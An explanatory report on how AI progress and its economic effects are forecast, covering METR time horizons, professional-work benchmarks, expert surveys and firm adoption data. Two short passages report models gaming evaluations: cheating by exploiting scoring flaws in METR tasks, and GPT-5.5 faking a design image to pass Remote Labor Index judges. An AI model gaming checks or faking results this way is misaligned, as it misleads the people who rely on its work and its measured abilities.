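The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. METR's older set of 228 tasks had only five that take people 16 hours or more, so its 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about human task times. A consistent error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that large would shift the projected date of a milestone by about five months.

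However, the same proportional increase in task length may be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Metavert's figures, the best models moved through most of this easier range during 2024, which may make the trend since 2023 look faster than it was on harder tasks. But the November figures show no slowdown so far.

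Some models cheat by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, which is a growing problem for the measurements. METR could not settle on a 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about 20 months of progress.

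Trend forecasts have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November the best models were at about a working week, close to her 40-hour figure, although METR had changed the tasks it used by then.

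### Why one study finds waves and the other a tide

Mertens and colleagues describe two ways for AI to improve. In a *crashing wave*, it quickly goes from failing to succeeding at tasks of a particular length, then does the same with longer tasks. In a *rising tide*, it improves gradually at tasks of all lengths. They found a rising tide, but they say METR's results look more like a crashing wave.

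The difference comes from how steeply success falls with task length. Mertens and colleagues refitted the data from Kwa and colleagues and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the −0.27 in their own data. If a model succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks, the steeper slope gives 34% on ten-hour tasks and the flatter one 53%. Success rates also rise at different speeds on the two sets of tasks. METR's figures imply that going from 50% to 99% success on a given task takes nearly three years. At 0.35 log-odds a year, the pace in the MIT example, it would take 13.

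Doubling times are a poor way to compare the studies. When success rates hardly fall as tasks get longer, a small improvement greatly increases the task length at which a model reaches a given success rate. The MIT data give a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's, even though success rates rose by only about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

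The MIT researchers checked several explanations for the different slopes. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed its slope only to −0.99. Workers' reports of how long tasks took would have to be wrong by an implausibly large amount, typically a factor of 5.5, to hide a slope as steep as METR's. Fitting each model separately also left most of the MIT curves flat. The researchers think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while theirs are open-ended.

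The subject of the work doesn't explain it, because computer and mathematical tasks in the MIT study had a slope of only −0.29. The number of steps that depend on one another probably matters more. If a program needs 20 steps to work and a model gets each right 95% of the time, the program works only 36% of the time, but a memo with one weak paragraph may still be usable. Every prompt in the study was also short and asked for a short answer, so a task that would take a person two days may have involved little more reading and writing for the model than a one-hour task.

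A flat curve doesn't prove that AI improves gradually on each task, though. Suppose a model always succeeds at six out of ten tasks of equal length and always fails at the other four. If the next model also succeeds at a seventh, average success rises only from 60% to 70%, but the change is sudden for people who do that task. METR found a partly similar pattern with GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The MIT study is good evidence that average ability across many occupations rises smoothly, but weaker evidence about any particular job, especially one that consists mostly of a single task.

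### Tests of paid professional work

Two newer tests use work that professionals do. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, built tasks from their own work. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the test has 1,320 tasks, which call for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and other outputs. An expert compares the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and chooses the better one or calls a tie.

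Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores rose roughly in a straight line and that the best models were approaching the experts. In a later update, the top model won or tied about 74% of comparisons. Counting ties can change the headline figure considerably. A model that wins 45% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 40% scores 45% if only wins count and 60% if ties count too.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index are far lower. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the test as 240 freelance projects, including architecture, video animation and game development, that took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. Human judges count a project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the test came out. About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for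 AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though The Decoder gives the score as 16.1%.

Because the starting point is so low, the choice of curve has the opposite effect from the one in the MIT example. Extending the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in a straight line gives 90% after nearly four more years, while extending it in log-odds takes only about 16 months because the S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle. Neither date is very reliable, because the 2.5% result represents only six projects and some of the improvement came from better software around the models, including a second AI that criticised the first one's work.

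AI models' success rate on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer, and the Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons don't fit this kind of work. Models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. This result agrees with the flat MIT curve and suggests that length is a good guide to difficulty in coding but not in most other remote work.

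These tests can mislead forecasters in different ways. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are too well-defined and self-contained for a high score to mean AI could do the whole job. Scores also depend on which tasks are chosen. GDPval samples well-paid, mostly digital occupations, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of visual work that current models do badly. METR notes that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that its 2-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an experienced colleague could.

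Graders' standards can change the result as much as a new model does. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human judges on older models but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge would notice the fake only by opening the 3D model. METR also found that scores drop substantially when graders look at the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

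Some organisations test models on their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard set for Epoch AI's employees. The test was small and limited to one organisation, but it included some of the newest models and the ordinary context that public tests leave out.

### If computing power grows more slowly

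All these projections assume that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that time horizons grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If computing power had been growing fourfold a year and slowed to twofold, its exponential growth rate would halve, and the horizon would double every 258 days instead of every 129. Lengthening the horizon from a workweek to a workyear would then take four years instead of two.

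The paper applies this rule to OpenAI's forecasts of its computing spending up to 2030, which imply slower growth later in the decade. The slowdown barely delays milestones that AI would reach soon, since most of the progress towards them comes before it. Milestones with longer tasks or higher success rates are delayed more, so a forecaster who requires 80% success should expect a longer delay than one who accepts 50%.

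Progress could also speed up, but perhaps only in some fields. Epoch AI found signs of acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding correct answers. A forecaster who applies METR's recent doubling time to legal advice or management assumes that the same training methods will work where answers are harder to check.

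## Asking experts for dates and probabilities

Forecasters often have no trend to extrapolate. For example, no series of test results shows how fast the US economy would grow if AI could run a research laboratory, so they ask people for their judgement. *Elicitation* means collecting such judgements in a structured way, usually as probabilities or dates. Whoever runs the survey has to define the event, choose the respondents, word the questions and combine the answers. Any of these choices can change the forecast date by years, and in one well-known case the wording changed it by decades.

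### Defining an event that people can check

A forecast can be scored only if people can agree afterwards on whether the event happened, so careful survey designers define in advance what will count. The Forecasting Research Institute applies such rules strictly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, though someone who had read only the headline forecast would probably have counted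 it.

Broad abilities are harder to define than government orders. LEAP defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. If a lawyer charges $400 to review a contract, an AI that did it for $2,000 would still be within this limit, so AGI in this sense could exist for years before most firms found it worth using. No instrument can measure all this, so the event panellists forecast is more than half of them agreeing that such a system exists.

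### Choosing whom to ask

The same question can get very different answers from different groups. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer from the 2,778 respondents was 2047. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters who were mostly early in AI careers and worried about the technology. Half of them expected such machines by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Some of the 17-year gap may exist because the groups answered at different times, but people who volunteer to forecast AI are also likely to expect a lot from it.

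Paying respondents and systematically inviting them reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For the survey of economic effects, Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and offered them $100 an hour. The survey took about eight hours, and only 147 experts, or 3%, completed it. Junior and European economists were more likely to take part, so the researchers gave other respondents more weight, which hardly changed the results. But weighting by age or region can't correct for differences in interest in AI, because nobody knows what the people who declined would have said.

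Many surveys also include *superforecasters*, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts someone as a superforecaster if they finished a year in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, or did very well in a similar public contest. Those contests were mostly about geopolitics. Superforecasters stayed accurate on such questions for several years, but that is only indirect evidence that they can forecast AI.

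### How the wording changes the date

Researchers can ask experts for dates in two ways. In what AI Impacts calls the *fixed-years* framing, respondents give the probability of an event by a stated year, such as 2040. In the *fixed-probabilities* framing, they give the year by which the event has a stated probability, such as 50%. The answers should agree, and asking the same person both ways can reveal contradictions, such as a 30% chance by 2040 but a 50% chance by 2035.

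The 2023 AI Impacts survey also contained a much larger inconsistency. It asked separately when machines could do every task and when they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The median answer for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do all tasks can do all occupations, so the two dates should be about the same. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them.

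The gap is much smaller for early dates. Respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would do all tasks by 2027 and a 10% chance that they would do all occupations by 2037. The previous year's survey also had a large gap, with medians of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Perhaps "task" makes researchers think of the self-contained tests they give their models, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a doctor or a manager is responsible for. A newspaper could accurately report either 2047 or 2116 as the date by which AI researchers expect full automation, but readers would learn more from seeing both.

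In a single year, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to what AI researchers think now. In July 2025, Katja Grace, the surveys' lead author, replied to AlexChalk's question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

The format of the answer also matters, particularly for unlikely events. In a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Format probably matters less for events with middling probabilities, but it could easily affect a forecast of a "small chance" of explosive growth.

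### Asking what would happen if AI advanced quickly

A forecast of economic growth in 2030 combines a judgement about how capable AI will be with a judgement about how that capability will affect the economy. *Conditional* questions separate these judgements by asking what would happen if AI reached a stated level. METR (2025) tried such questions in a small pilot on the speed-up of AI research. Karger and colleagues used them for the US economy, surveying 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

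Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- *Slow progress:* AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- *Moderate progress:* AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- *Rapid progress:* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work and can compress years of research into months or days.

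On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Respondents then forecast the economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn. In the table, the chance of rapid progress is each group's average, and the other figures are medians. Growth is the average annual rate over the five years before the date shown.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth to 2030, overall | Growth to 2030, if rapid | Growth to 2050, if rapid | Labour force participation in 2050, if rapid |
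|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 55% |
| General public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 58% |

The AI experts and the economists hardly differ on growth up to 2030. Even if progress is rapid, the AI experts' forecast is only 0.4 percentage points higher, though the gap widens to 1.8 points by 2050. Forecasts vary more within each group than between the two. A quarter of the AI experts gave slow progress a chance of 16.5% or less, while another quarter gave it 60% or more.

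Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Overall, economists expected it to fall to 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, or to about 59% and 55% if AI progress is rapid. Much of that fall is due to an ageing population. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid and slow scenarios. From 62% in February 2026, participation falls by 7 percentage points by 2050 in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 in the slow one. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people at today's population, which they round to 10 million. The two scenarios might also differ in other ways, so this is only a rough measure of AI's effect.

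Economists' written explanations help show why they expected AI to advance a lot but growth to change little. According to Karger and colleagues, many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

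Respondents saw charts of past growth next to the survey questions, which may have encouraged caution. Superforecasters relied on past trends more than any other group did. Even so, the economists' 2.5% is above eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which are close to 2%.

Economists also predicted which occupations would grow by 2030. Their predictions had no relationship with the β exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, so the economists were clearly not treating high exposure as a forecast of job losses.

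### The trouble with three scenarios

Respondents had to divide 100% among the three scenarios, with no option for AI stalling or advancing beyond the rapid scenario. Anyone who expected little progress had to put that probability on the slow scenario, even though it includes household robots. The 39% is therefore the chance that the slow scenario is the closest match of the three, and part of it covers outcomes in which AI is much less capable than that scenario describes.

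Each scenario also combines abilities that may advance at different speeds. By METR's measure, a model passed 50% success on day-long software tasks in February 2026, the month the survey closed. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, but this is close to the slow scenario's standard for software, nearly five years early. Robots are not similarly ahead. Someone who expects excellent software and clumsy robots in 2030 has no scenario that fits, and two people who both choose "rapid" may be imagining very different economies. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but say respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

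In LEAP's first wave, which used similar scenarios, forecasters estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The organisers at first reported this as a 23% chance, but a predicted share of panellists is different from the probability of a scenario. A forecaster who is sure that half the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 50%, and so might one who sees an even chance of everyone choosing it and of nobody choosing it. The organisers corrected their wording after critics pointed this out.

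### Combining the answers and checking that they fit

Most surveys report the median because a few extreme answers can't move it far. If five people forecast growth of 2%, 2%, 2.5%, 3% and 15%, the median is 2.5% and the mean is 4.9%. The median is safer if the fifth person misread the question, but it hides their view if they meant 15%.

Conditional forecasts allow a useful check, because a forecaster's overall expectation should equal the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. For the economists' growth forecasts to 2030, the scenario medians were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%:

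0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

This matches their overall forecast of 2.5%. For 2050 the same sum gives 2.6%, close to their forecast of 2.5%. The AI experts' figures for 2050 match less closely, since their scenario forecasts of 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3% average about 3.7%, but their overall median was 3.0%.

That does not prove the AI experts contradicted themselves, because medians don't average the way means do. Suppose three people think slow and rapid progress are equally likely. One expects 3% growth either way, another expects 1% if progress is slow and 6% if it is rapid, and the third expects 3% and 6%. Their overall expectations are 3%, 3.5% and 4.5%, with a median of 3.5%. The medians for slow and rapid progress are 3% and 6%, which average 4.5%. The two group figures differ by one percentage point even though each person's forecasts are consistent. Such gaps are more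 likely when people disagree a lot, as the AI experts did about 2050.

The economists' headline forecast is low largely because they expect growth of only 3.3% a year even if progress is rapid. With that figure, the same sum can't give average growth above 3.3%, however likely rapid progress becomes. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and shrinking the other two probabilities in proportion, lifts average growth only from 2.5% to 2.8%. Keeping the 14% but assuming that rapid progress brings growth of 8% a year, roughly the five-year average in the extreme case of Korinek and colleagues, lifts it to 3.1%. Making both changes lifts it to 5.2%.

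LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, up from 10% in the original survey. The median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys. LEAP's computer scientists forecast higher growth, with medians of 3.0% overall and 5.0% if progress is rapid.

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. This contradicts Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that the disagreement was mainly about AI itself. Karger and colleagues divided the variance, a measure of spread, in all the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario, and 16% came from disagreement about growth within a scenario. The other 5% came from differences between scenarios, and disagreement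 tied to how likely each scenario is made up only 0.3 percentage points of that.

These shares depend on how much respondents think AI affects growth. If they expect similar growth in every scenario, disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities can't add much to the spread. In an invented example from Karger and colleagues, two forecasters expect growth of 6% to 8% under rapid progress and about 2% otherwise, and differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variance. Cunningham's argument could therefore still hold among people who agree that very capable AI would greatly raise growth, but the survey shows that few economists believe this.

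### Repeating the questions

Surveying the same people again shows whether they have changed their minds. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of LEAP experts who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely match a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters started from a lower estimate of AI's impact and moved further.

The panel's first surveys also asked how much Americans would use AI at work. The median expert forecast that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024, while the public's median was 10%. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also forecast about 10%, or 24% if AI progress is rapid. All these figures count augmentation as well as automation.

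In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI as defined above. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date as 2050 and the median superforecaster's as 2047. Both dates are conditional. Respondents first gave the chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, with a median of 80%, and then gave dates assuming that it would. The chance by 2050 is therefore:

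0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their view. Their conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 become 20% and 60% overall, and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These overall figures are approximate because multiplying two median answers doesn't necessarily give the same result as multiplying each expert's own two answers and then taking the median.

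The same wave asked about METR's time horizons, and evidence on those forecasts came much sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours.

Experts also gave a 50% chance that a model would reach a time horizon of 8 hours at 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, the horizon would have to double about every two years to meet the experts' date. At METR's measured pace of one doubling every four to six and a half months, a horizon of 3.1 hours would grow to 8 hours by some point between about October 2026 and the turn of the year. If 80% horizons are still four to ten times shorter than 50%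 horizons, the best models in November, whose 50% horizon was about 40 hours on METR's newer tasks, had already reached an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours.

This matters for the AGI dates because the experts could look up years of data on the measure they were forecasting and still expected progress to slow sharply. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown over a longer period, but their forecasts for 2026 were too cautious.

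In June and July 2026, LEAP asked experts about economic growth again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one in ten chance that growth would be at least 10%. For developing economies, the median forecast was close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some respondents thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poor countries' usual route out of poverty.

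### What track records show

The best evidence on how well these groups forecast AI comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that the organisers have scored. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts in the field 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

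A single mistake about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four misses in the same direction, so they are weaker evidence of bias than four independent misses would be. Forecasters also did not underestimate progress in every technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both were far more accurate than the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to combine forecasts. But it did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Many questions were about things that change slowly, which favours such a formula, so the result may not hold for sudden changes. Where there is a trend, as with time horizons, a forecaster should start from it and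 ask for strong reasons before accepting an expert's much later date.

Track records are less useful for predicting dates decades away. In the tournament, people who did well on short-term questions were no more likely than others to hold any particular view of long-term risks. The organisers can score the next set of questions in 2030. One is whether AGI will exist by then, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

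## Estimating how fast firms adopt AI, and what has changed so far

AI changes the economy only when people use it, so a forecaster also needs an adoption rate. No survey measures adoption as a share of the tasks AI can do. Most count the firms or workers that have used AI at all, and a few estimate the hours spent using it.

Suppose a law firm has ten lawyers who each work 40 hours a week. Four use AI for their jobs, three of them every week, and together they spend 24 of the firm's 400 weekly hours using it. Adoption is 100% if measured by firms, 40% by workers who use AI at all, 30% by workers who use it weekly, and 6% by hours worked.

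### What counts as use, and whom to ask

The US Census Bureau runs the main official survey of AI use by firms, which asks about 200,000 employers every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then changed the question from whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The result jumped to about 18%, so joining the two series would make the change in wording look like a boom in adoption.

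On the broader question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau changed the wording again that month, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new wording seems to have made little difference to firms' answers.

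These percentages weight all firms equally, whether they have three employees or 50,000. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32% of workers. By October, AI use had reached 41% among firms with at least 250 employees and 21% to 24% among those with fewer than 50, according to Willison's averages of recent surveys.

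Other researchers survey executives or workers, or track payments. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives results from a national survey of workers, and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study by Gallup and two other organisations. Ramp, which handles business spending, counts the customers that pay for AI each month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's index with other measures.

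| Who or what | What counts as use | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives in four countries | The firm uses AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Ramp's business customers | Any payment for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% | Benaich |
| US workers | Any use of generative AI for the job | May 2026 | 45% | Nordqvist |
| US employees | Use of AI at least weekly | Published October 2026 | 28% | Chalfant |
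| US firms | Any use in the past two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| US work hours | Hours using generative AI | May 2026 | 6.3% | Nordqvist |
| US work hours | Hours saved by generative AI | May 2026 | 2.2% | Nordqvist |

Some of the differences come from who answers. According to TechInformed's summary of a Federal Reserve (2026) staff note, respondents know different things, disagree about whether minor uses count and may want to seem up to date. An owner, for example, may not know that staff use chatbots. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms had adopted it for a business function. Only about 10% of firms replied to their survey, and those that didn't may use AI differently.

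Payment records don't rely on people's memory, but they have gaps. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's figures miss free tools and AI features built into other software. AI companies' usage logs, the basis of observed exposure, show what people type but often not what job they do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers who classify chats tend to put too many into generic activities shared by many occupations. For example, a request to tidy up an e-mail could come from an estate agent or a surgeon.

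Bick and colleagues instead asked workers about their tasks. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the study, more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. For individual tasks, at least half of workers use AI in less than 3% of cases.

Of these measures, the share of hours is closest to the adoption rate forecasters need, but it still has to be divided by exposure. If AI is used for 6.3% of work and could help with 30% of it, the average β score from *GPTs are GPTs*, adoption is 21%. The wider ζ score of 46% lowers this to 14%, and the narrower α score of 14% raises it to 45%. This conversion is rough because hours and tasks are different units. Still, a forecaster who takes an adoption rate from one study and an exposure score from another can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

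### Why early estimates are fragile

Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few firms try it, others copy them once the results are known, and growth slows when most of the remaining firms have little use for it. A common equation for this is the logistic curve:

ln(*a* / (*K* − *a*)) = *r*(*t* − *m*)

Here *a* is adoption in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling at which adoption stops, *r* is the speed, and *m* is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the left side is the log-odds of adoption.

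Early data show how fast adoption is growing but almost nothing about the ceiling. Suppose firms used AI for 6% of the tasks within its reach in 2025 and 10% in 2026. One forecaster thinks they will eventually use it for all these tasks, while another expects liability and habit to stop them at 25%. Both can draw a curve that fits the data exactly:

| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 25% |
|---|---|---|
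| 2024 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 16% | 15% |
| 2028 | 25% | 19% |
| 2029 | 37% | 22% |
| 2030 | 50% | 23% |

In 2027 the curves are only 1.6 percentage points apart. The Census figure moved by almost as much, 1.4 points, between two surveys early in 2026, so another year of data might not show which forecaster is right. By 2030 one forecast is more than double the other. Small errors in the data also affect the forecasts. If the true figure for 2025 were 7% instead of 6%, the curve with a ceiling of 100% would reach only 35% in 2030.

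Forecasts of the share of work hours assisted by AI also depend on the assumed growth curve. Generative AI assisted about 4% of US work hours in November 2024 and 6.3% in May 2026. Extending this in a straight line gives about 13% in mid-2030, while a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 20%. The 18% forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is close to the logistic curve, while the economists' 10% would require growth to slow soon.

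Firms' plans are useful for forecasting over shorter periods. TechInformed reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' expectations with what they did six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. Later plans were more accurate, and recently firms have slightly underestimated adoption. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20% to 23% of firms surveyed between December and May expected to be using AI within six months. By the start of November, 25% were using it.

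### The case for slow spread

Electricity is the usual precedent for AI adoption. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories around 1900 and about half of it only around 1920. Steam-powered factories ran all their machines from long rotating shafts, and many owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. But this often required a new building, and many owners kept the old one until it wore out.

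Many firms now use AI in a similarly limited way. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help workers with their tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones.

Reorganising also costs money before it raises output. Suppose a firm's 100 employees each produce one unit a day, and it assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 95 units from the same 100 employees, so measured productivity drops by 5%. If the redesign later makes everyone 10% more productive and the five return to their old jobs, output rises to 110. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the *productivity J-curve*. The dip appears because official statistics count the cost of the redesign but do not fully count the new way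 of working as an investment.

Because of the J-curve, in which productivity dips before it recovers, weak productivity growth is little help in judging whether AI will raise productivity. A firm that spends money on a useless redesign has the same dip but no recovery. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to follow early adopters for several years and check whether their productivity rises above that of similar firms.

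In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor add that firms must adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" were ones doctors had already found. Hospitals can discover such flaws only by testing a tool on their own patients, and they would still need to do so with a better model.

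Narayanan and Kapoor also cite figures showing that about 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That share has since risen, but only to 6.3%.

Change could be slow overall but fast in particular jobs. The labour economist Guy Berger expects the whole process to take "years and probably decades", with occasional rapid transitions in single roles at different times (Berger 2026, *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*). Because these transitions would be staggered, national adoption would rise gradually, and the national rate would be a poor guide to how much warning workers in any one job will have.

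### The case for faster spread

Electrifying a factory meant buying motors and often putting up a new building, whereas most office workers already have everything they need to use AI. The expensive new equipment is in data centres, and AI companies sell access to it by subscription. Subscribers can also get a better model overnight without doing anything, while a factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy one.

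A more capable AI model can also lower the cost of its own adoption. To use AI for more than drafting, a firm may have to connect it to a customer database, convert old records and write new instructions for staff. Firms used to need scarce specialists for such projects, but AI agents that write software can now do part of the work.

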